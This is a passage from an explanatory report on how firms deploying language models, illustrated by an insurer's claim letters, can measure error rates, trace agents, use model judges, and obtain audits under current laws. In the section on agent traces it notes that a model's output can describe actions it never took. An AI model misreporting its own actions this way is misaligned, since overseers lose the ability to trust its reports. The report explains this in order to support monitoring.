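| 20 | 0 | below 14% |
| 300 | 0 | below 1% |
| 200 | 6 | 1.1% to 6.4% |
| 500 | 15 | 1.7% to 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 30 | 2.0% to 4.3% |

Six errors in 200 letters suggest a rate of 3%, but the insurer could be sending anything from 110 to 640 bad letters a month. It would have to read about 1,100 letters to get within one percentage point of the true rate. The total number of letters hardly matters, so a firm that sends a million a month has to read barely more of them than one that sends 10,000.

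These ranges assume that readers find every error in the sample. If they find only 60% of the errors and report six, the sample probably contains about ten, and the best estimate of the error rate rises from 3% to 5%.

Software can also track simple measures across all letters, such as how often handlers edit a draft or how often the model refuses cover. If refusals double overnight, the insurer knows within a day that something has changed, though not whether the new refusals are wrong. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) describes tools that score a sample of live outputs and raise an alarm when quality drops. It adds that few organisations can reliably assess the quality of live outputs, as opposed to basic measures such as response times.

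When the provider updates the model, the insurer needs to compare the old and new versions. With a separate sample of 200 letters from each version, it would usually miss even a doubling of the error rate from 3% to 6%. It would need about 750 letters from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that change. Running both versions on the same claims gives a more precise comparison and leaves handlers less to read, since they can skip claims where both letters state the same facts. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed kept older models running alongside new ones because switching could break its agent's workflow.

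### Checking what an agent did

A tester who reads only an agent's final message can miss errors the agent made along the way, because the message can still be correct. Suppose the insurer's agent correctly tells a customer that it has paid £750 for a repair. The log might show that it paid twice, opened another customer's file, or read last year's policy, which happened to have the same excess. The double payment wastes £750, opening the file breaches the other customer's privacy, and reading old policies will cause a wrong payment as soon as somebody's excess changes.

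Singh (2026), in *Evaluating Deep Agents using LangSmith on AWS*, warns that a single bad tool call (a request the agent makes to other software) can cause errors throughout a workflow. If each of ten steps has a 2% chance of going wrong and any mistake spoils the result, the agent will fail about 18% of the time. The log shows which step went wrong, which the final answer usually doesn't.

Engineers call the step-by-step log a trace. A useful trace records the model's version, its instructions, the documents it read, each tool call with its result, and any human approval. Langfuse (2024), which makes tracing software, points out that two runs of the same request can diverge purely because the agent had different documents or memories. Without a record of that material, the insurer may be unable to reproduce a failure. If one agent hands part of a job to another, the trace has to cover both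 agents.

The insurer should take this record from the systems the agent used, because the model's output can describe actions it never took. The insurer can then check every action against simple rules, such as one that holds any second payment on the same claim. People or a model judge (a language model that grades model outputs) can read a sample of complete traces for mistakes that no rule covers. Many agents still produce short traces. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 68% took at most ten steps before a person stepped in.

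Model judges can grade traces well if they have specific criteria. *SecRespond* (2026) tested agents that respond to computer break-ins, using three model judges to grade the agents' recorded steps against a detailed marking scheme. A security expert graded a sample covering 60 of the checkpoints without seeing the judges' scores. The expert and the judges differed by at most one point on 98% of those checkpoints. The result depends on a single expert, and few insurers will have such a detailed marking scheme for claims.

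### How many deployers test and monitor

Among people who build agents, recording what an agent does seems to be more common than testing it. The main survey is by LangChain, which sells tools for both. It covered more than 1,300 practitioners in November and December 2025, according to nocode.tech's *The LangChain Report Proves Quality, Not Cost, Is Killing AI Agents*. KDnuggets' *The State of Agent Engineering Report Overview* reports that 89% of respondents had some form of observability, a way to inspect what their agents do.

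LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* reports that 52.4% of respondents ran offline evaluations, on prepared test cases, and 37.3% ran online evaluations, on live use. In LangChain's earlier survey, *State of AI Agents*, the figures were 39.8% and 32.5%. Testing may be spreading, although different people answered the two surveys.

Of the respondents to LangChain's survey who already had agents in production, 94% had some observability and 71.5% could trace every step. These figures don't show whether anyone reads the traces, and a firm can store a complete record of 10,000 claims without knowing its error rate. About 43% of all respondents had no agents in production, which partly explains why so few evaluated live use. The respondents may also be keener on testing than most firms, and some of them probably build agents to sell rather than to use.

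Other surveys suggest that stricter practices are even less common. MSP Channel's *Over 70% of global organisations are developing AI applications* reports that 33% of the software professionals surveyed by the testing company Applause in 2025 used red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail. Van der Maden and colleagues cite a study of Microsoft teams which found that only 36.3% had proper evaluation mechanisms, even though Microsoft has more AI expertise than nearly any deployer. According to Insurance Business' *Widening ‘AI proof gap’ exposes weak governance behind board-level enthusiasm*, only one in five organisations in a 2026 survey had tested a plan for responding to AI failures. An insurer without such a plan might detect a rise in wrong refusals and then spend days working out who is allowed to switch the model off.

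Pan and colleagues provide the best independent evidence on how teams evaluate agents, but their sample is small. Their study, which first appeared in December 2025, drew 306 survey responses, of which 86 described agents in production or in a pilot. Only 31 of those respondents answered the question about evaluation methods, and they could choose more than one:

| Evaluation method | Share of 31 respondents |
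|---|---|
| People verify outputs | 74% |
| A model judge grades outputs | 52% |
| Rules check outputs | 42% |

Those 31 were not a random sample, since the researchers recruited through events at Berkeley, an online course, social media and their own contacts. They also left out projects that never reached a pilot, which removes many failures. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share using human verification could be anywhere from about 55% to 88%. The researchers advise against treating the figures as estimates of how common each method is.

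The interviews are more useful because they show how teams combine the methods. Every interviewed team that used a model judge also used human reviewers. The judge scored its confidence in each response, and experts reviewed the low-confidence cases along with a random sample of the high-confidence ones. The sample can reveal errors that the judge made with high confidence and that might otherwise go unnoticed. One team, whose agents helped clinicians get insurers' approval for treatment, otherwise learned of errors only through delayed consequences, such as financial losses or late approvals for patients.

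### How well a model can judge

The insurer could give a model judge the claim file, the policy and the draft letter, and ask whether the letter contains a material error. The judge could read all 10,000 letters cheaply, but the insurer would need to know how often the judge was right.

Early results were encouraging. Strong judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat, according to research that *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites. But raw agreement can be misleading. If 3% of letters are bad, a judge that passes every letter will agree with a perfect reader 97% of the time without finding a single error. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa:

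kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A perfect judge scores 1, and the judge that passes everything scores 0.

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges, including models from early 2026. On MT-Bench, where a judge picks the better of two chatbot answers, 85% agreement with people corresponded to a kappa of only about 0.48. Ties probably explain part of the gap, because the 85% leaves out pairs that people called equal, whereas kappa seems to include them. With two equally common answers, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70.

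A model that judges one task well can judge another poorly. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 models on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, where the answers are objectively right or wrong. The insurer therefore has to test a judge on its own letters.

Model judges also do worse when the task is open to interpretation. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three model judges and three people scored legal reasoning about human rights cases. The models' scores correlated only weakly with the people's average (0.16 to 0.33), although the models agreed with each other more than the people did. The people barely agreed on some of the scores, so their average was a poor standard. If an insurer's experts can't agree on whether a letter is fair, they can't check whether a model judge is right about it.

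Finding specific errors can be hard too. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors in 55 research papers and asked two models to review them. The models found 12.1% of the errors, and 22.2% when instructed to cross-check figures and claims. Both were older open models that did far worse than the best AI reviewer in Litvak's test. Research papers are also much longer than claim letters.

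Judges have biases that a deployer can sometimes avoid. One is favouring an answer because of its position when two are compared. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that even a fairly strong judge, MiniMax-M2.7, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when they swapped the order of the answers. Repeating the test doesn't reveal this bias. Two of the judges that Norman and colleagues tested gave almost the same verdicts every time but still strongly favoured one position. An insurer avoids the problem if its judge grades one letter at a time. If it asks the judge which of two model versions wrote the better letter, it should ask in both orders.

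Evidence is mixed on whether an answer's length affects the verdicts of models used as judges. Norman and colleagues found almost no link. Yang and colleagues, using a test designed to mislead judges, found that harmless padding swayed the stronger judges in about 13% of cases. Judges also tend to favour their own text, or text that resembles it, so a model is not ideal for judging its own output.

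Changing the judge can change the score even if the letters stay the same, so the insurer should record which judge it used, its instructions and its raw answers. An experiment by Yang and colleagues, in which two judges debated before deciding, shows why. The debate appeared to raise accuracy by as much as 32 percentage points. But their software counted some unreadable answers as votes for option A and didn't record how often this happened, so they couldn't tell how much of the gain was real.

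### Why a second model may make the same mistake

An insurer might use several judges to catch each other's mistakes. This works well if their mistakes are independent. If three judges each miss 20% of errors independently, only 0.8% of errors will get past all three. If they always miss the same errors, the second and third judges won't catch anything the first one missed.

The evidence suggests that models share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas guessing would have produced a match a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. A model judging another's answers tended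 to overrate models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one.

Later work found similar results with panels of judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth depends on the average correlation between its members' errors, which was 0.391:

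independent votes = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, and when all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. The best single judge did about as well as the panel or better. Kohli deliberately included many items that people disagree about and counted the majority view as correct, so some of the answers counted as wrong may be reasonable readings. People would have less room to disagree about a rule that compares two numbers in a letter.

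Models also share errors in other tasks. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family or the style of instructions did not remove the shared errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone.

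*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a study in which a panel of several small judges matched human raters better than one large judge did. Kohli's explanation is that a panel can beat its average member without beating its best one. A panel may therefore still suit an insurer that doesn't know which judge is best. But software that compares the excess in the letter with the policy record is cheaper, and there is no reason to expect it to share a language model's misreading of a clause.

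### Correcting the judge's count

Suppose the insurer's judge flags 80% of bad letters and 5% of good ones. These invented rates are probably generous, given how many planted errors judges have missed. With 300 bad letters among 10,000, the results are:

| | Bad letters | Good letters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 240 | 485 | 725 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 9,215 | 9,275 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

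The judge flags 7.25% of the letters, more than twice the true error rate, because the few mistakes it makes about good letters add up. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction from 1978 that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests. A judge that flagged 5% of good letters would flag 5% of all letters even if none were bad. Each percentage point of bad letters adds 0.75 points, since the judge flags 80% of bad letters instead of 5%. So

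error rate = (7.25% − 5%) ÷ (80% − 5%) = 2.25% ÷ 0.75 = 3%

The insurer can also use the judge to choose which letters handlers read. If handlers catch 60% of the errors they see, reading only the 725 flagged letters catches 144 errors, compared with 180 for reading all 10,000. At £2 a letter, reading the flagged letters costs £1,450, or about £10 per error caught. Reading the other 9,275 would cost £18,550 and catch 36 more errors, at about £515 each. Handlers might catch more than 60% of the errors in the flagged letters, because a third of those letters are bad and people find more errors when errors are common. The 60 bad letters that the judge didn't flag may still include the most harmful ones, so the insurer needs to know what is in them.

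Estimating the error rate this way takes a lot of hand-checking. If the insurer measures the 5% on a sample of 200 good letters, the true figure could be between 2.4% and 9%. The corrected error rate could then be between zero and about 6%, which is no more precise than reading 200 random letters and counting the errors. To find 100 bad letters for measuring the 80%, handlers would have to read more than 3,000 random ones.

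Copying the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed is more efficient. If handlers read all 725 flagged letters and a random 500 of the others, and find every error in them, the insurer will know its error rate to within about 0.7 percentage points. Reading the same number of letters chosen entirely at random would give a margin of about one point. This method doesn't rely on the 80% and 5% figures, because handlers count the bad letters the judge flagged and use the random sample to estimate how many it missed.

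An insurer that does use the correction has to measure those two rates again after each model update, because a judge's accuracy can vary with the model it is judging. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured how well a judge could tell right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 with answers from one model and 0.09 with answers from another. In one comparison that used the same correction for both models, the estimate confidently ranked the worse model higher.

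The same thing could happen to the insurer. Suppose an update doubles the error rate to 6%, but the errors are now subtler and the judge flags only 40% of them. It would flag 240 of the 600 bad letters and 470 of the 9,400 good ones, or 7.1% of the total. If the insurer still used the old rates, the correction would give (7.1% − 5%) ÷ 0.75 = 2.8%, and it would conclude that its letters had slightly improved.

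## What can an audit tell a deployer, and do audits happen?

An audit is a structured examination of a system, or of how an organisation runs it, against stated criteria, by people who are not responsible for running it. Their independence matters because an insurer, for example, can misjudge its own error rate after an update without noticing, and its customers have only the insurer's word for the result. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that the meaning of "auditing" an AI often remains vague, even in law. An auditor might examine the provider's model, the deployer's own system or the deployer's management of its AI, and a good result for one of these is only weak evidence about the others.

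### Model, system and management

An auditor of a provider's model needs access to the model, the provider's internal test results and a set of criteria, such as a limit on how often the model helps someone who asks how to make a biological weapon. If the model meets the criteria, a deployer has better reason to believe the system card. But neither the audit nor the card can give an insurer the model's error rate on the insurer's own letters.

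To audit the insurer's own system, the auditor needs its logs, a random sample of letters with their claim files, and an agreed definition of a material error. A clean result shows that the error rate was low, but only for that insurer's letters over the period sampled.

An audit of management relies mostly on documents and interviews. The auditor checks whether the organisation knows which AI systems it has, whether somebody is responsible for each one, and whether staff follow the rules about testing. A clean result shows that the organisation has sensible procedures and follows them, but not that the letters are correct.

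New York State's Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, whose office audits public bodies, has published audits of this kind. One covered four state agencies, including the prison and motor vehicle departments, according to BABL AI's *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight*. Public Personnel Law (2025), a blog that reprinted his announcement, reports that the auditors found no inventory of the AI the state used and too little central guidance for checking that the AI was accurate. The auditors could find both problems without testing any output.

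Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports on a later audit of New York City, which relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools. A city spokesman replied that the latest annual report listed a record number of tools. But agencies can't report models they don't know are in the software they bought.

### What an ISO certificate covers

Private firms can pay for a similar examination. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for managing AI. It applies to any organisation that provides, develops or uses AI, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. An insurer that bought its model could therefore seek a certificate for its claims department.

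The audit has two stages. NSAI, Ireland's standards body, first reviews the organisation's documents, the scope of the certificate, management's commitment and the design of the controls. It then examines whether the organisation has put the system into practice and whether the system works. The organisation keeps the certificate through periodic follow-up audits, according to *ISO 42001 explained* by DQS, a company that sells certification.

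The certificate covers the management system, not the accuracy of any output. The insurer might have a written testing policy, a named person in charge and records of every test, while 3% of its letters contain a material error. An auditor might object if the records showed that staff had tested only 20 letters, but a customer could not learn the error rate from the certificate.

Buyers also need to read the audit's scope. The vendor Aguardic warns that nobody checks whether the audit covered the product being sold. A company that sells claims software could hold a certificate for its fraud detector and show it to an insurer buying its letter-writing assistant.

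### New York City's hiring law

The best evidence on whether deployers obtain legally required audits comes from hiring. New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. The city's consumer protection department, DCWP, began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

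The city enacted the law in 2021, before ChatGPT came out, and did not write it for language models. It covers software that assigns applicants a simple output, such as a score or ranking, but only if the employer relies on that output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions. The law could cover a language model that scores CVs, but probably not one that drafts rejection letters.

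The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance. The impact ratio for women is 40% ÷ 50% = 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact (the four-fifths rule). Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this particular law.

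Few employers have published audit reports or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. The study attributes this to employers judging for themselves whether the law applies. An employer that gave slightly more weight to an interview than to the software's score would need no audit, even if another employer using the same software did.

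The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have been looking for an auditor or may have posted the report where the students couldn't find it. The study calls this "null compliance", because an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

Some employers may also have commissioned an audit and kept it private. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year by the study's estimate. Publishing a low impact ratio could help someone bring a discrimination case that costs the employer far more. This may be one reason 96% of the ratios in that study's reports were above 0.8.

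After hundreds of hours of searching, Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 audits in 44 reports by November 2024. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one. Of the audits, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier 96% because a report could contain dozens of ratios.

Many of the audits gave little information about how the employer's own tool treated its own applicants. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same software, and reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably included results from the same analyses. Auditors may also use test data when there is too little real data. At least one audit generated applicants' scores at random, which would tend to give every group similar scores no matter how the tool behaved.

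Most audits (83%) also lacked the race or sex of some applicants. In the example above, suppose the employer doesn't know the sex of another 20 applicants. If all 20 were women and none advanced, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 120, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.67. If all 20 were women and all advanced, it would rise to 1. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The share fell to 28% when they assumed, more realistically, that the unknown applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others.

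When an employer buys its software, the vendor usually holds the data and inner workings that an auditor needs. Gerchick and colleagues report that auditors who described their experiences in *Auditing Work* (2024) had trouble getting data. An insurer that commissioned an audit of a third-party model could have the same problem unless its contract with the vendor gave the auditor access.

The city did little to enforce the law. DiNapoli's office called DCWP's enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and flagged one problem. In the same group, DiNapoli's office found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. Some of those employers might have had a good explanation.

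DCWP struggled most when employers had neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's summary, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reprinted. The law makes this problem hard to avoid, since an employer that decides it is exempt doesn't have to tell anyone. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that DCWP has agreed to adopt most of the recommendations. Timko and Schmidt wrote it for DCI Consulting, which conducts these audits and would gain customers from stricter enforcement.

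### Who is qualified to audit?

A deployer that wants an audit also has to judge the auditor. The standards body ISO (2025) has published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets competence requirements for the bodies that certify organisations to ISO/IEC 42001. Other kinds of AI audit have had no such rules, but governments are beginning to write them.

CIO Dive reports that California's governor signed two bills on independent checks of AI in September 2026. One directs a state agency to regulate organisations that assess the risks of AI systems. The other, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct a "covered" audit, which assesses the internal controls an organisation needs to comply with state law.

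Registered auditors must describe their methods and the standards they apply, and keep the evidence for their findings for ten years. They may not audit their own work or negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. An earlier draft would also have banned them from taking such a job for a year afterwards. Each report must list anything within the audit's scope that the auditor didn't assess, and any important gaps in access or evidence. That list would help a deployer see what a clean result doesn't cover.

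Registration does not test an auditor's competence, and the register must include a notice that the state does not endorse the auditors on it. At a hearing on an earlier version, the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature because no objective standards existed for judging auditors, according to Citizen Portal. A supporter compared the auditors to the accountants who check companies' financial statements. Accountants have agreed standards to check against, which AI auditors mostly lack, so the Chamber's objection had some merit. But a register with a complaints system could at least help the state find out which auditors do poor work.

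Illinois requires audits but has no register. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers developers that have annual revenues above $500 million and train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. From 2028, these developers must hire an independent auditor every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires them to have such audits.

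The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer complies with the Act, which mainly concerns the developer's plan for preventing catastrophes, meaning incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The developer must also publish each new model's intended uses and supported languages. An insurer in Chicago may therefore benefit a little from the audit, but the auditor has no duty to check whether the model can explain a burst-pipe clause.

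The Act requires "demonstrated competence" but no licence. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) argues that the Act describes a profession that does not exist. Accounting firms know how to audit an organisation but lack experience with the largest models, while the specialists who test those models often have research ties to the developers. The Act bans financial interests but not research ties as such, so some of these specialists may still qualify. Both writers work for a company that sells AI assurance and would benefit from a recognised profession.

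The British government is trying to develop outside "assurance", its broader term for checking AI systems and the way organisations manage them. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* considered three ways to guarantee the quality of outside assurers and concluded that the market was still too young for firms to be certified, according to the law firm Wiggin (2025). BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* reports that a consortium launched in June 2026 will instead write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills assurers need and work out what information they need access to.

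| Measure | Whom it binds | What it means for a deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Employers using certain hiring tools | It must obtain a bias audit every year |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that choose to seek a certificate | No duty, though customers may ask for one |
| AB 1405 | Auditors | It must use a registered auditor for a covered audit |
| SB 315 | The largest developers | No duty |
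| UK consortium | Nobody | It may become easier to find a competent auditor |

Of these measures, only the New York City law requires a deployer to get an audit, and it covers only hiring and promotion. None of them would require the hypothetical insurer to let an outsider check its claim letters.

### Is an audit worth having?

The insurer might still choose to have an audit, because its own staff picked the test cases and the pass mark, and they may not want to tell their manager that the system they built is unreliable. An outsider has less reason to overlook errors. The Comptroller's review of DCWP shows how much a second examination can find. It identified 17 problems where DCWP had found one, although a stricter reading of the law could explain part of the difference.

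Audits could also let buyers compare products. If every vendor of claims software had to measure material errors the same way, the insurer could choose the product with the lowest error rate. New York's experience suggests that a shared formula isn't enough. An impact ratio can't exceed 1 by definition, yet 54% of the audits Gerchick and colleagues studied had at least one ratio above 1, mostly because auditors disagreed about which group to compare the others with. The city's rules also leave auditors to decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). Gerchick and colleagues recommend a standard format and a central public collection of audits, which would make such differences easier to spot.

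One objection is that auditors check too little. Local Law 144 covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability, and its audits don't measure whether a tool picks good employees. Auditors have criticised the law, including Galdon Clavell and González Sendino in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025). The two run an audit business and would have more to sell if the law required more tests. Lawmakers can widen the criteria, but an audit needs somewhat narrow criteria to give a clear answer, because an auditor can count wrong deadlines much more reliably than unfair letters.

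Organisations also usually pay their own auditors. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor that declared tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants, and they found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. Employers with bad results may not have published them. Illinois forbids developers from making payment depend on the result, but an auditor who wants to be rehired still has a reason to be lenient. A public auditor such as the Comptroller avoids this problem, though no public office could examine every company that uses a language model.

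The hardest problem in auditing language models is that the next update can make the results out of date. Even requiring an audit every year doesn't guarantee fresh results. Of the 25 New York reports from 2023, the researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13, and some successors seemed to reuse data from the same period. Without version numbers, readers couldn't tell whether the software had changed.

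An audit of the insurer's testing would stay useful longer than an audit of one version of its model. Suppose the insurer's staff have found 15 errors in a sample of letters. An auditor rereads the same letters and finds those 15 and ten more, so the staff caught at most 60% of the errors. The insurer can then improve how its staff check letters before the next model update, when they will have to measure the error rate again without the auditor.

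## What do laws, regulators and contracts require of deployers?

Few laws require deployers to hire an outside auditor. More require them to train staff, keep records or put a competent person in charge of a system. But the strictest duties cover only certain uses of AI, and many do not apply yet.

### Which uses the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. It applies to deployers in the EU and to those elsewhere if people use their systems' output in the EU, so a British insurer has to follow it when it uses an AI system to write to a customer in Dublin. The EU amended the Act in July 2026. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows how the wording changed.

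Most of the duties concern "high-risk" systems. These include certain products that need an outside safety assessment, such as some medical devices, and the safety components of such products. They also include systems for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, marking exams, scoring borrowers and policing, but not ordinary office work.

| What an insurer might use a language model for | High-risk? |
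|---|---|
| Summarising meetings or drafting emails | No |
| Drafting letters about home insurance claims | No |
| Answering customers on its website | No, but customers must know that it is AI |
| Ranking job applicants | Yes |
| Pricing a person's life or health insurance | Yes |

A system for a listed use can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow procedural task. Software that sorts job applications by date would probably be exempt. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, which means automatically evaluating them from their personal data.

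The list of high-risk uses leaves out some that matter a great deal to customers. An insurer that wrongly refuses to pay for a burst pipe can cost a family thousands of pounds, but using a model to draft the refusal letter does not trigger the high-risk duties. Insurance and consumer law still apply to the letter, whether a person or a model wrote it.

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for products. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the amendments delayed them by 16 and 12 months, to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

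The EU did not postpone the transparency duties in Article 50, which have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A deployer that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must label it, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility. This exemption gives publishers a reason to claim that a person reviewed the text, and the Article sets no minimum for how thorough the review must be.

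### What deployers of high-risk systems have to do

Suppose an insurer buys software that ranks job applicants. Under Article 13, the provider has to supply instructions that state how accurate the software was in tests, how accurate the insurer can expect it to be, and what could make it less accurate. Where appropriate, the instructions must also state how well the software works for particular groups of people. Under Article 9, the provider has to decide before testing which measures it will use and what thresholds the software must meet.

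This is much closer to what a deployer needs than a typical system card. But the accuracy figure still comes from the provider's tests, and the insurer's applicants may differ from those in the test data.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, "remain aware" of automation bias, override its output and stop it. It does not require anyone to measure how many of the system's errors these people catch. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must, in most cases, separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it.

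Article 26 sets out the insurer's own duties. The insurer must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, tell workers before using it on them, and stop using it if it may endanger people's health, safety or rights. It must keep any system logs it controls for at least six months. If the vendor runs the software on its own computers, the insurer may need a contract to get the logs. Financial institutions that follow existing EU rules on internal governance automatically meet the basic monitoring duty.

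A deployer can also become a provider by accident. Suppose the insurer's recruiters ask a general chatbot, instead of the specialist software, to rank the applicants. They have given the chatbot a new, high-risk purpose, so under Article 25 the insurer takes on a provider's duties, including testing the system and writing its instructions. The chatbot's original provider normally has to help by sharing documents, known failures and access for testing. But if it clearly prohibited customers from turning the chatbot into a high-risk system, for example in its terms of use, it doesn't have to help, and the insurer could have to meet those duties without this information.

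### AI literacy and information about models

One duty also applies to the home insurance letters. Since February 2025, Article 4 has required every provider and deployer to address its staff's AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way. At first, they had to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level" of literacy. Since the amendments, they only have to take measures to "support the development" of literacy, and need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. A short course would meet the new duty more easily than the old one, but the measures must still suit the staff's experience and work.

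Article 53 requires companies that develop general-purpose models, including large language models, to give firms that build on a model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. Annex XII lists the minimum, which includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, release date, size, accepted formats and training data sources. It does not include an error rate for any particular job.

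This information goes to firms that build AI systems, not to those that only use them. An insurer that builds its own claims assistant on OpenAI's model counts as the assistant's provider and can ask for the documents. An insurer that buys a finished assistant depends on its vendor to pass on the relevant information.

### How banks manage the risk of models

Banks were dealing with faulty models long before ChatGPT, through a practice they call model risk management. A bank lists its models, ranks them by how much damage they could do, has each one checked by people who didn't build it (validation), and monitors their results.

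In Britain the main text is SS1/23, a statement of principles for banks from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England. It has applied since May 2024, mainly to banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need, and does not bind insurers. Under it, a named senior manager should be responsible for the bank's framework. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank, describes the principles as "technology-agnostic" but written with AI in mind. She was answering MPs who had accused the Bank of a "wait and see" approach.

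The American equivalent was the 2011 guidance SR 11-7. In April 2026 three federal agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. A footnote excludes generative AI and agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the agencies won't criticise a bank just for ignoring it. They can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or broken laws.

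A large American bank therefore has detailed guidance for a formula that scores borrowers, but has to rely on its general risk management for a language model that writes to them. An opinion article, American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), criticises the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out the hardest questions themselves.

### Why the usual validation fits language models badly

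Validators traditionally examine a model's "conceptual soundness", meaning whether its theory, assumptions and inputs make sense. With a loan formula, they can check that a higher income raises the score and ask why the applicant's postcode affects it. A large language model consists of billions of numbers, and hardly any of them has a meaning of its own that a validator could question. The provider also usually keeps the training data secret.

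Validators also compare a model's predictions with what happened later, such as whether a borrower repaid. But if a model writes a letter that states the wrong excess, the bank finds out only if somebody looks it up or the customer complains. To test the letters, the bank has to pay experts to mark a sample, which is slower and leaves more room for disagreement.

Participants in the Bank of England's roundtables made a similar complaint about traditional validation. The revised American guidance partly reflects this complaint for the models it does cover. It suggests that comparing some of them with other models may be more practical than reviewing their theory. It also says that banks should monitor the results of a vendor's model even if the vendor withholds the code. Both ideas would suit language models fairly well, so it is a little odd that the guidance excludes such models. The agencies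 may have wanted to learn more first. The OCC, which supervises national banks, announced that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of generative AI and agents.

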